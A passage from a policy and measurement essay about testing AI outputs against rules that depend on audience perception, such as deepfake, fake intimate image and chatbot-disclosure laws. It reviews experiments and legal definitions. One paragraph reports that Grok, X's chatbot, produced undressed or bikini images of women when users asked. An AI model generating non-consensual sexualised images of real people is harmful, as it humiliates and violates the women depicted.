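# Measuring AI harms that depend on how an audience perceives an output

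## Harms that depend on what a viewer or reader believes

A perception-dependent standard counts an AI system's output as harmful only if some audience would perceive or believe a certain thing about it, such as that a picture shows a particular person, a recording is genuine, a statement is true or a chatbot is human. Defamation law, laws on fake intimate images and the policies of online platforms contain rules of this kind. Testing AI systems against these rules is difficult because it requires knowing how an audience would perceive the output, which can't be determined by inspecting the output alone.

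Many harmful outputs are easier to assess because the harm doesn't depend on what the audience believes. Correct instructions for making a poison work even if the reader thinks they are a joke, so a chemist can grade them from the text alone. A fake photograph, however, defames someone only if people take it to show that person. Under New Mexico's jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Concerning the plaintiff*, a defamation claim fails unless the recipient of the communication reasonably understood it to refer to the plaintiff.

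Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a town councillor accepting an envelope of cash, and posts the result in a local online group. There are three ways to find out how people would interpret the picture. An evaluator can show it to a panel, a sample of people who judge outputs under set conditions, or run a classifier, a program that assigns the picture to a category or gives it a score. A court can also decide what a reasonable person, a hypothetical ordinary observer, would have thought.

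### Recognising, believing and being misled

What people would make of an output can mean several things. Identifiability is whether viewers or listeners would think the output depicts a particular real person. Apparent authenticity is whether it looks or sounds genuine to them, whatever its origin. Deception here means that the output leaves its audience with a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it.

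A picture can identify someone, look like a photograph, or deceive viewers without doing all three, as changes to the councillor's picture show. If it were redrawn as a newspaper cartoon, the whole town would recognise him, but nobody would take it for a photograph. If the generator got his face slightly wrong, the result would look like a real photograph of a stranger and identify no one. A genuine photograph of the councillor collecting raffle money for a charity would deceive viewers if it had a caption about bribes. This kind of deception is common. *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran* (Tuquero, 2025) found AI-made pictures among the false ones, but also pictures out of context and recordings of video games.

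A deepfake can mislead viewers even when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this with a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, is secretly filmed in a bar and seems to admit to taking a bribe. In their first experiment, 75 people watched a deepfake version, with one actor's face swapped for another's, after a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. Another 100 watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Of the warned viewers, 53.3% judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 12.0% of the others. Of the 52 warned viewers who said they believed the video was a deepfake, 53.8% still judged him guilty because of what was in it.

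It isn't clear how far this carries over to real politicians. Carter is fictional, so participants may have judged him guilty only within the story, as they would a film character, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of how they framed the task. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment with 1,250 people in the UK, though again with a fictional case. Their deepfake shows a supposed witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning lowered the guilt ratings, but they stayed higher than among people who saw no video. The politician is identifiable because the witness names him, even though he never appears on screen.

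### Likeness as a matter of what viewers agree on

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, looked through Western court cases for the trait that makes a picture a likeness, and concluded that there isn't one. They write that "a consensus of viewers" defines likeness, so on their account, measuring the face would not settle whether a picture shows a given person.

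Their cases support this reasonably well. A man sued the rapper Cardi B because an album cover showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was hidden. The court left the jury to decide whether the figure was identifiable enough as him to cause confusion. In Israel, Nespresso sued a competitor that had cast an actor resembling George Clooney, the star of Nespresso's adverts. The Supreme Court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, since the competitor meant to ridicule rather than imitate.

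Bariach and colleagues define a likeness as a visual depiction that sufficiently identifies a person and is likely to leave viewers uncertain whether it represents that person. The second condition is a problem for measurement because, read literally, it excludes a picture so good that nobody doubts it represents the person. That can't be the intention, because the definition is meant to cover outputs that people are likely to perceive as an identifiable person. It seems cleaner to measure identifiability by itself and treat doubts about authenticity as a separate question.

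Requiring consensus may also be too strict. Defamation Update's *Identification*, a New Zealand legal guide, says it can be enough that some readers would reasonably take a statement to be about the plaintiff. Under either standard the answer has to come from viewers, but if the councillor's picture reaches ten thousand strangers and forty neighbours, the neighbours could be the ones who count.

Bariach and colleagues also distinguish between pictures that harm the person depicted whoever is looking, such as those showing nudity, and pictures that are harmful only when the viewer has the relevant background knowledge. The councillor's picture is of the second kind, because a viewer who doesn't know that he votes on planning applications sees only a man with an envelope.

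### How a picture was made and how it looks

Apparent authenticity is easy to confuse with provenance, which is how an output was made, whether by a camera, a person or an AI system. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) point out that "AI-generated" describes how an image was made and gives little idea of how people will see it. They varied apparent authenticity and provenance independently. Thirty people in a laboratory looked at AI-made and real faces, each with no label, a label saying "Made with AI" or a label saying that a human had made it, so some of the labels were false. Electrical responses at the scalp differed with the label but not between AI-made and real faces. However, people's gaze rested more briefly on the AI-made faces whatever the label.

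Thirty people is a small sample for a finding of no difference. The paper's introduction also describes AI faces as indistinguishable from real ones, yet the researchers selected their AI faces because an online sample of 169 people had agreed that they looked AI-made. The design is still the right one, because researchers need to vary source and label independently to see which of them viewers are responding to.

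Outside the laboratory, AI-made and genuine pictures can each look real or AI-made. In October 2026 the Australian MP Jason Wood posted an AI-made picture of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, alone at a deserted American airport. Wood presented it as evidence of a diplomatic snub, according to Atkinson in *Liberal MP shares fake AI image of PM's airport arrival*. It can persuade only people who take it for a photograph. The White House has posted AI-made cartoons that hardly anyone would mistake for photographs. People also sometimes disbelieve genuine pictures. When Senator Mitch McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility in July 2026, people online called it AI-made and pointed to the blurry print on his newspaper. In *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026), two forensic experts said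 they had found no sign of AI generation, and one of them attributed the blur to ordinary resolution and compression.

| | Taken as real | Taken as fake |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-made** | Albanese alone at the airport | The White House's cartoons |
| **Genuine** | An ordinary press photograph | McConnell in rehabilitation |

A detector of AI-made images can at best find the row. A standard about apparent authenticity is concerned with the column.

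The grid's rows and columns are less distinct than they look. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) describes a photograph of the arrest of the civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong. The homeland security secretary's account posted the original, and then the White House posted a version altered to show her crying. Because the arrest was real but the tears were added, the altered picture belongs partly in each row. A label can be enough to move a recording from one column to the other. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky told 38 people that an unedited video was a deepfake. On a scale from −3 (definitely not a deepfake) to +3 (definitely one), these viewers gave it an average rating of 0.97, compared with −0.18 among people who had only read a general warning that deepfakes exist. If the councillor's photograph were genuine, his easiest defence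 would be to call it AI-generated.

Viewers also disagree with one another, and some tend to answer "real" whatever they see. Researchers therefore score this tendency (response bias) separately from the ability to tell real content from AI-generated content (sensitivity).

### Five things to settle before measuring

A platform might ban realistic images that falsely show a real person committing a crime. Before anyone can test the councillor's picture against that rule, someone has to decide whose perception counts, what to ask them, under what conditions they should see the picture, what to compare their answers with, and how large an effect is enough.

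The reference audience, meaning the people whose perception counts, comes first because the choice of audience can reverse the result. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, told Huamani that people who spend their lives online recognise the White House's altered images as memes at once, while their grandparents may not, and may ask the family about a picture because it looks real. The gap between audiences would be even wider for the councillor. A national panel would hardly ever recognise him, so his measured identifiability would be close to zero, even for a picture that could ruin his career locally.

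The wording of the question matters because viewers can interpret it in different ways. Clark and Lewandowsky asked their first group, "Do you think the video shows what actually happened?", to find out whether viewers thought someone had manipulated it. Some participants answered about the noise over the soundtrack. Others objected that hearing a man describe an event is not seeing the event, and others judged whether Carter's account was accurate. The researchers concluded that the answers were meaningless. "Is this picture real?" would have much the same problem in the councillor example, since viewers could take it to mean whether a camera took the picture, whether the bribe happened or whether the man shown is the councillor.

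What viewers believe also depends on the setting, including the screen size, the caption, any warning, and how long and how closely they look. Clark and Lewandowsky cite earlier work in which people had particular trouble spotting deepfakes on a phone. They also excluded 29 people from their first experiment for failing an attention check, which for the deepfake group was a question about the last seconds of the video. This is sensible in an experiment, but people who half-watch a clip while scrolling would fail the same check, and they are a large part of the audience for deepfakes outside the lab.

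A comparison is necessary because some people make the error even without the feature under test. Of the viewers who saw the Carter video but could not hear him confess, 12.0% found him guilty. A group that sees a version without the feature is called a control condition, and subtracting its 12.0% from the 53.3% leaves a net rate of 41.3 percentage points. The meaning of this difference depends on what the researcher removes. Clark and Lewandowsky removed only the incriminating words, whereas Spearing and colleagues removed the whole video, so the latter's difference includes any effect of seeing a witness at all. For the councillor, a good control might be the same picture with a sheet of paper in place of the cash.

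A measurement also needs a threshold. In an invented example, 80 of 100 residents recognise the councillor, 45 think the picture is a photograph, and 30 come away believing that he took a bribe, compared with 5 in the control group. Whether the platform's rule covers the picture depends on which of these figures matters and how high it has to be, and real rules often specify neither. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) found that existing legal guidance on intimate images does not specify how similar an output must be to a person, which features count, or whether an automated tool has to decide as a human investigator would. Researchers have to specify their criteria. Mitrevska and colleagues planned to count a face as reliably AI-looking only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around its average rating was above 60 on a scale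 of 0 to 100. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but stating it lets others argue for a different one.

### Reliability and validity

Once an evaluator has made those choices, the number they produce can still be unreliable or invalid. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what the standard is about. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between agreement under the same conditions and agreement with what a measure is meant to capture.

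The Carter experiments give a rough check of reliability because the researchers ran the same deepfake with the same warning twice. In November 2022, 53.3% of warned viewers found him guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1% in April 2023. The figures for the control groups were 12.0% and 10.4%. The second round had only 34 warned viewers, so chance could easily produce the six-point gap. Two raters also sorted participants' written reasons reliably, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These results don't establish validity, because the same numbers could recur and still reflect how people play along with a story. Spearing and colleagues say that they measured agreement with the accusation rather than accuracy, because their case has no true answer.

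Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is in general a problem of social-science measurement, like measuring ideology or democracy, where the concept is abstract and people dispute what it means. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the four-level scheme they adapt from political science fits perception-dependent standards well. The first level, the background concept, is everything people might mean by a word such as "realistic". The second, the systematized concept, is one explicit definition, such as that residents who see the picture in a news feed would take it for a photograph. The third level is the instruments, such as a questionnaire or a classifier, and the fourth is the measurements they produce.

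They complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. In the councillor's case, that would mean reading "realistic", choosing a detector of AI-made images and reporting its score. Even if the detector were always right about whether an image was AI-made, it would not measure apparent authenticity.

Validity is also hard to check because an abstract concept has no agreed set of right answers. Wallach and colleagues therefore list several kinds of partial evidence. One can check whether a measurement agrees with other sound measurements of the same thing (convergent validity) and whether it differs from measurements of other things (discriminant validity). If residents' ratings of how genuine the picture looks follow how much they dislike the councillor, the panel has been measuring dislike. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes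 content validity as whether an evaluation covers the whole concept or only the part that is easy to measure. A face-matching program used to test identifiability would have missed both the tattoos on Cardi B's album cover and the politician whom the fake witness only named.

Certifying an instrument once does not make it valid for every use. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Wallach and colleagues also want validity checked in each new context. An online panel might give a good estimate of how many strangers would take the councillor's picture for a photograph, but that estimate would be poor evidence of what his neighbours concluded about him.

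## What laws and platform rules ask an evaluator to measure

Wallach and colleagues want researchers to write down one explicit definition before they choose a measurement instrument. Legislators and platforms have already written definitions for fake intimate images, election deepfakes and chatbots, though apparently without measurement in mind. These definitions typically specify whose perception counts and roughly what that person would have to believe. They rarely cover how the person encounters the output, what to compare their answers with, or how many people the output has to fool.

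### Fake intimate images in US federal law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person online without consent, whether the images are genuine or fake. The Act defines a fake, or "digital forgery", as an intimate depiction of an identifiable individual, made by software or other technical means, that "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person" is "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

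"Indistinguishable" has at least two readings, which call for different experiments. Read literally, it means that a reasonable person could not pick out the forgery from among genuine pictures. To test this, a researcher would mix the two kinds and check whether a panel's sensitivity to the difference was close to zero. On a looser reading, it means that a reasonable person who sees the picture alone takes it for genuine. A picture with slightly waxy skin might meet the looser standard but not the literal one, because viewers often notice a flaw only when they have something to compare it with. The literal reading is also hard to test in practice, since many victims have never posed for an intimate photograph and there is no authentic depiction to put beside the fake.

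The phrase "viewed as a whole" leaves it unclear how labels count. If someone prints "AI-generated" across the picture, a reasonable person looking at all of it could presumably tell it from an authentic one, so a defendant could argue that it is not a digital forgery.

The Act gives evaluators an audience, the reasonable person, for judging whether a depiction looks authentic, but none for judging whether the person in it is identifiable. It defines an identifiable individual as someone who appears at least partly in the depiction and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a unique birthmark, is displayed in connection with it. A distinctive tattoo would probably qualify, and "in connection with" might even cover a profile photograph posted next to a headless body.

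Prosecutors have more to prove when the person depicted is an adult, including that the publisher intended or caused harm. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted or their representative. A platform can hardly convene a panel for each request in that time. In practice, the complainant provides much of the evidence of identity by coming forward.

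### The EU's definition of a deep fake

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations and professionals to label deep fakes they make with AI. It defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

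Kristof Meding and Christoph Sorge argued in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) that the definition of a deep fake is underspecified. They followed a digital photograph from the camera's sensor to the editing app and found no obvious point at which processing turns into manipulation. One hard case is Best Take, a feature on Google's phones that combines people's best expressions from several shots into one group photograph. The people in the photograph were all present and did all smile, but perhaps not at the same moment. Meding and Sorge also asked whether an edit must be perceptible to a person to count as substantial.

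The European Commission, the EU's executive, has since tried to fill some of these gaps with guidelines, whose text is in its *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that officials approved the text on 20 July as a draft that would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers translations.

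Paragraph 113 explains each clause of the definition. For resemblance, the European Commission asks for "a high level of similarity" between the content and its subject, which the deployer (the organisation using the AI system) establishes by objectively comparing distinctive features. This seems like a test that a face-matching program could run, and it fits badly with the view of Bariach and colleagues that a likeness exists only where viewers agree on one.

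The Commission's reading of "existing" is more surprising because it goes well beyond the word's ordinary meaning. A simulated person counts if they exist, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. A photorealistic stranger can therefore be a deep fake, even if nobody could identify the person shown. An organisation that published a version of the councillor's picture with the wrong face might still have to label it. The Commission's reason is that such content can be a major source of deception, which is fair, since an invented witness can mislead people as well as a copied one can. Flying humans, dragons and elephants driving cars fall outside the definition if they have no potential to mislead.

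The "authentic or truthful" criterion contains two questions. In the guidelines, content is authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source or creation, and truthful if what it represents is correct. Content can be truthful without being authentic, as in one of the Commission's examples, where a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulates the staff on the past year's results. The results may be accurate and the executive may have approved every word, but the Commission lists the video as a deep fake, presumably because employees could take it for a recording. An evaluator therefore needs a separate question for each property. According to a footnote, the criterion is also distinct from deception in EU consumer law, so an evaluator can't assume that evidence gathered for one will serve for the other.

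Paragraph 116 of the guidelines partly answers Meding and Sorge. AI edits to minor aspects of existing material, such as removing a passer-by or correcting the colours, might not produce a deep fake. That depends on how the edit affects people's perception of authenticity or truthfulness in the particular case. A retouched background may therefore be harmless in an advertisement but misleading in a news photograph. A researcher could test this by showing the original to one group and the edited version to another, then comparing what they believe about the scene. Best Take remains a difficult case because improving a smile resembles the "cosmetic adjustments" that the guidelines tolerate, but authenticity also covers "the accurate unfolding or course of an event".

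### The average viewer and the most easily misled

The AI Act also requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. This person is the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. In paragraphs 42 to 45 of the guidelines, the European Commission sets out two steps for applying this standard. Providers first work out who is likely to use the system, including people outside the target market whose use they could reasonably foresee. They then assess how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is, given the context.

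The standard depends on who is in the audience. If the audience probably includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider has to expect less of its average member. The provider can expect more if only specialists can use the system. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers can count as obviously artificial, but a helpdesk chatbot does not if people may take its replies for a human's.

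The Commission sets a high threshold for obviousness: the average person must have "almost no doubt left". It warns that knowing chatbots exist doesn't mean recognising one in a conversation. Providers have to "assess and demonstrate" obviousness, but these paragraphs contain no method for doing so, and a provider could either survey users or just write a memo about the interface.

For deep fakes, paragraph 115 replaces the average-person standard. Deployers have to consider the diversity of the foreseeable audience, especially children, the elderly and people with lower digital literacy or general knowledge. If the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to these groups, this "may suffice" to make it a deep fake.

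The difference could easily decide a case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 residents see the councillor's picture, of whom 40 are over 75. Thirty-six of the 360 younger residents and 20 of the 40 older ones take it for a photograph. That is 14% of all the residents, which suggests that the average resident isn't fooled, but 50% of the older group. With only 40 people in that group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%, so an evaluator who expects paragraph 115 to matter should recruit many more people over 75 from the start.

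An evaluator also needs to define subgroups before seeing the results. A group made up of the people a picture fooled has an error rate of 100% by definition, and an evaluator who tries enough ways of dividing the audience will find a group that did badly by chance. Age groups can be defined in advance. Low AI literacy is harder to use, because a literacy test that includes spotting fakes would select people for the error being studied. The guidelines don't set a minimum size for the vulnerable part of the audience or a rate of error within it.

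In practice the two tests may be closer than they appear in paragraph 115. Under paragraph 45, a provider can't rely on obviousness if the public can use the system and that public includes vulnerable people for whom its artificial nature is less obvious. The average member's perception therefore matters little for a general-purpose chatbot, because the presence of people who might be confused is enough to require a notice. It really matters only for systems with a restricted audience. One of the approved examples, a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, likewise depends on the character being obviously artificial to all users, "including vulnerable persons".

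The European Commission's question-and-answer page leaves most of this out. It mentions audience composition and expectations for deepfakes, but not that deceiving a vulnerable part of the audience may suffice. It also refers to cases where the intended audience doesn't expect authenticity, whereas the guidelines refer to the intended and reasonably foreseeable audience. A company relying on the page could test only its intended viewers and think it had complied.

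Setting gets more attention in the guidelines than in most laws. Under paragraph 114, the deployer judges whether content is a deep fake by considering it as a whole, in the environment where people will see it. Photorealism alone doesn't decide the question. Cinema audiences expect artificial backgrounds, so these usually don't make a film a deep fake, but a digital replica of a dead actor probably does. The deployer's intentions are irrelevant, as are viewers the deployer could not reasonably have foreseen, such as outsiders who see a leaked company newsletter.

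If a political consultancy posted the councillor's picture in a public local group, the foreseeable audience would plausibly include elderly residents. If a neighbour made and posted it for fun, the labelling duty wouldn't apply, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. This standard therefore doesn't cover some of the deepfakes that matter most to their victims, no matter how many people think they're real.

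Satire adds a second perception test. Deep fakes in evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works still need a disclosure, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so content whose nature might be unclear to the audience doesn't qualify for this lighter treatment. The two tests seem almost contradictory, because a satirical deep fake must falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone and also be plainly a joke. It could meet both conditions if most people see the joke and a vulnerable minority miss it, but that minority is also a reason to call it ambiguous. Films avoid the problem more easily, because viewers can know a story is fiction and still believe they are watching a real actor.

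### Election deepfakes, companion chatbots and platform rules

California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, restricted deceptive election media in the 120 days before a vote. It covered content that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" of what it showed. Content depicting a candidate also had to be reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects, and the person distributing it had to act with malice, meaning they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An evaluator would have needed one study to test whether people believed the content was authentic and another to test whether it changed their opinion of the candidate.

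Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advert imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The law failed mainly on free speech grounds, which better measurement would not have changed. But Mendez also objected that almost any altered content could count as harmful if an arbitrary person online made the decision. He also criticised the compulsory label for parody, which had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

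Another California law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support. The operator must clearly disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person talking to it would be misled into believing it was. This is nearly the reverse of the EU rule, which requires notice unless it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI. If a hypothetical 30% of users were unsure, an EU provider would have to give notice, because that is too much doubt for the AI to count as obvious. A Californian operator could argue that the reasonable person was among the other 70%.

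SB 243 also doesn't specify when in a conversation to ask people whether they think the companion is human. Someone may know on the first day that it is software and be less sure after a month of nightly conversations. For users the operator knows are minors, the law requires disclosure regardless of what they believe, with reminders at least every three hours. California's 2018 bot law depends instead on whether whoever used the bot intended to mislead people about its artificial identity, which a panel can't measure.

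Platform rules also depend on how people perceive content. In January 2020 Meta announced that it would remove AI-made videos if the editing wasn't "apparent to an average person" and "would likely mislead someone" into thinking the subject had said something they hadn't. This test refers to two audiences, an average person who would miss the edit and an unspecified person who would likely be misled.

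The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered the rule in February 2024. Someone had looped a clip of Joe Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest to make it look like groping. The board let the video stay up, partly because it wasn't made with AI and changed what Biden appeared to do, not what he appeared to say. The board also thought the edit was so obvious that it was unlikely to mislead the average user, which a small panel could have checked. Later that year, Meta moved from removal towards labelling.

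Since March 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. The word "easily" implies a threshold, but YouTube doesn't specify one. Clearly unrealistic content, such as someone riding a unicorn, is exempt. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a similar standard for the largest ones. Their measures against systemic risks can include prominently marking media that "falsely appears to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission notes that this covers fakes made with any tool, whereas the AI Act's duty covers only those made with AI.

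### The EU ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing the intimate parts of "an identifiable natural person", or such a person engaged in sexually explicit activities, if the person has not explicitly consented to that material being generated (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

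This wording does not specify whose perception decides whether material is "realistic" or a person is "identifiable". The material has to look or sound real in some sense, but nobody has to believe that it is. "Identifiable" might mean that viewers would recognise the person, or it might have the broader sense used in data protection law, which covers people who can be identified indirectly. On the broader reading, a body that no viewer would recognise could count if the file name or an accompanying post identified the person.

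The ban also applies to systems, while most of the other rules apply to single outputs. Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). To test this, an evaluator would have to make many attempts to obtain prohibited images, judge each result for realism and identifiability, and decide how many failures "adequate" safeguards may allow. A successful attempt with a real person's photograph produces the material the ban is meant to prevent, so the evaluator would need volunteers who had explicitly agreed to this.

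Guidelines for the ban may soon clarify some of this. The Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### How much each rule leaves blank

The table includes what the Commission's guidelines add to the AI Act. "Blank" means that the rule gives an evaluator nothing definite to use.

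| Rule | Audience | Question | Setting | Comparison | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, digital forgery | Reasonable person | Can they tell it from an authentic depiction? | Viewed as a whole | An authentic depiction | Indistinguishable |
| AI Act, deep fake | Foreseeable audience, possibly only its vulnerable part | Does it falsely appear authentic or truthful? | Foreseeable context of use | Blank | Blank |
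| AI Act, obvious AI | Average member of the foreseeable audience | Is it obvious that this is an AI system? | Context of use | Blank | Almost no doubt |
| EU nudification ban | Blank | Is it realistic, and is the person identifiable? | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| California AB 2839 (struck down) | Reasonable person | Does it appear to be an authentic record? | Blank, apart from the election period | Blank | Blank for belief; "reasonably likely" for harm |
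| California SB 243 | Reasonable person using the chatbot | Would they be misled into thinking it human? | A conversation of unstated length | Blank | Blank |
| Meta's 2020 rule | Average person, and "someone" | Is the edit apparent, and does it mislead about words spoken? | Blank | Blank | "Likely" |
| YouTube's disclosure rule | A viewer | Could they mistake it for something real? | Blank | Blank | "Easily" |

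The comparison column is almost empty, which is probably the easiest gap to overlook. Some viewers in the Carter experiments found the official guilty without hearing him confess, and none of these rules specifies whether an evaluator should subtract such viewers. The rules also contain no percentages. Misleading advertising law has a longer history of turning such wording into survey questions and numbers, although the numbers come from courts and survey experts, not the statutes.

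A legislature may have good reason to leave the threshold blank. If a statute said "25% of viewers", people would be encouraged to design fakes that fooled 24%, and the right figure surely differs between a prank and an election. But an evaluator who reports that a picture "is a deep fake under the AI Act" has chosen values for several cells of this table that the law leaves blank.

### Intimate fakes that nobody believes

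A more basic objection for intimate images is that belief is the wrong thing to measure. A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude picture of her can suffer even if they all know it is fake. Someone has made a sexual image of her without her consent, other people are looking at it, and she has to keep working with them. A panel's unanimous judgment that the picture is fake would not measure any of this harm.

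Viewers often know that a sexual deepfake is fake. Visitors to MrDeepFakes, a large site for such videos that closed in 2025, could tell from its name. Around the start of 2026, X users publicly replied to women's photographs asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Anyone reading the thread could see the original photograph, the request and the result together. The women still objected. These pictures are of a kind that Bariach and colleagues say harms the person depicted, whoever views them.

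The objection is serious for the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of a digital forgery. A crude or conspicuously labelled fake may humiliate its subject and still fall outside the definition because it is distinguishable from an authentic picture. Under California's 2019 civil law on sexual deepfakes, a disclaimer that the person did not take part in the material or did not authorise it is no defence.

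Some laws go further and depend only on likeness. New York's right of publicity lets people sue over the commercial use of their name, portrait, picture or voice without consent, even if nobody mistakes the portrait for a photograph. In 1978 Muhammad Ali sued *Playgirl* under this law over a drawing of a nude Black man in the corner of a boxing ring. The caption called the man "Mystery Man", but the accompanying verse referred to "the Greatest", Ali's name for himself. The court found that the drawing was recognisably Ali and granted a preliminary injunction, although hardly any reader could have believed that he had posed for it.

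Even in that case, the court had to consider perception, because it had to decide whether the man in the drawing was recognisable as Ali. The objection therefore means that an evaluator doesn't need to measure apparent authenticity or deception but still needs to measure identifiability, often with a much smaller reference audience. It may be enough that the woman's colleagues recognise her, or that she recognises herself. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it, although the image still has to look like a photograph or film of the person.

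There are reasons to keep some requirement of realism. In 2016 an art collective put up naked statues of Donald Trump in several American cities. The statues showed an identifiable person's intimate parts without his consent, so a criminal law based only on likeness would cover them, along with much rude political cartooning. A realism requirement excludes most of this from the law, but it also excludes the cruder sexual drawings of private people.

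The EU ban seems a reasonable compromise if "realistic" means that an image looks like a photograph, whether or not anyone believes it is one. A questionnaire can easily separate the two. A researcher can tell the panel that all the pictures are AI-made and ask how closely each resembles a photograph. The answers would then be about appearance, and a label on the picture should affect them less than it would affect answers about whether the picture is genuine.

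Whether viewers believe a fake picture is real still affects how much harm it does. A teacher may lose her job as well as her privacy if her pupils' parents believe it, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act counts reputational and financial harm alongside psychological harm. An evaluator estimating the harm would want to know how many people believed the picture, even where the law doesn't require it.

The objection is much weaker for the councillor, because most of the harm from an accusation of bribery comes from people believing it. If everyone in town knew that the picture of him with the envelope was fake, and thought no worse of him for it, he would have been insulted but his reputation would have suffered little.

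## How courts decide what a reasonable person would believe

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, California's companion chatbot law and defamation law all rely on the judgment of a hypothetical reasonable person. In a lawsuit, a judge or jury decides what that person would believe. As a measuring procedure, this means that one judge or up to a dozen jurors consider a single disputed output and the parties' evidence, then answer yes or no.

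### Who decides and what they see

In an American civil case, the defendant can ask a judge to dismiss the claim at the outset. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the claim could succeed. If the judge lets the claim proceed, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which the judge can grant only if the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. Cases that get past this stage and don't settle go to trial, often before a jury.

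The meaning of a court's decision depends on the stage of the case. Suppose the councillor sues the man who posted the picture of him with the envelope, and the man replies that everyone in the group would have known it was a joke. If the man asks for summary judgment, the judge considers whether a reasonable member of the group *could* have taken the picture seriously. If so, the question goes to a jury, even if the judge suspects that most members took it as a joke. At that point the councillor has shown only that a reasonable member could have believed the picture.

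Judges and jurors also see the picture in different conditions from the neighbours. They already know it is fake, because that is what the lawsuit is about. They can study it for as long as they like, and each side's lawyer tells them what to notice. A researcher running a panel would try to avoid all of this. Jury selection also tends to remove people who know one of the parties, so most jurors would be strangers who could not have recognised the councillor, and his neighbours would have to testify that they recognised him.

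Courts tell jurors to combine the evidence with their everyday experience and not to do their own research. In some kinds of cases, that evidence can include a consumer survey.

### The Pepsi commercial and the fighter jet

In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a federal judge in New York decided without a jury how viewers would understand a television commercial. *Contracts Class Simulation* (Mark, 2024) reprints the opinion for law students. The commercial advertised merchandise available for points from Pepsi packaging. A teenager modelled a T-shirt for 75 points, a leather jacket for 1,450 and sunglasses for 175. He then landed a Harrier fighter jet next to his school's bicycle rack and said it "sure beats the bus", while a caption listed the jet at 7,000,000 points. John Leonard noticed that he could buy points for ten cents each, so he raised about $700,000, sent PepsiCo a cheque and asked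 for the jet, which cost roughly $23 million.

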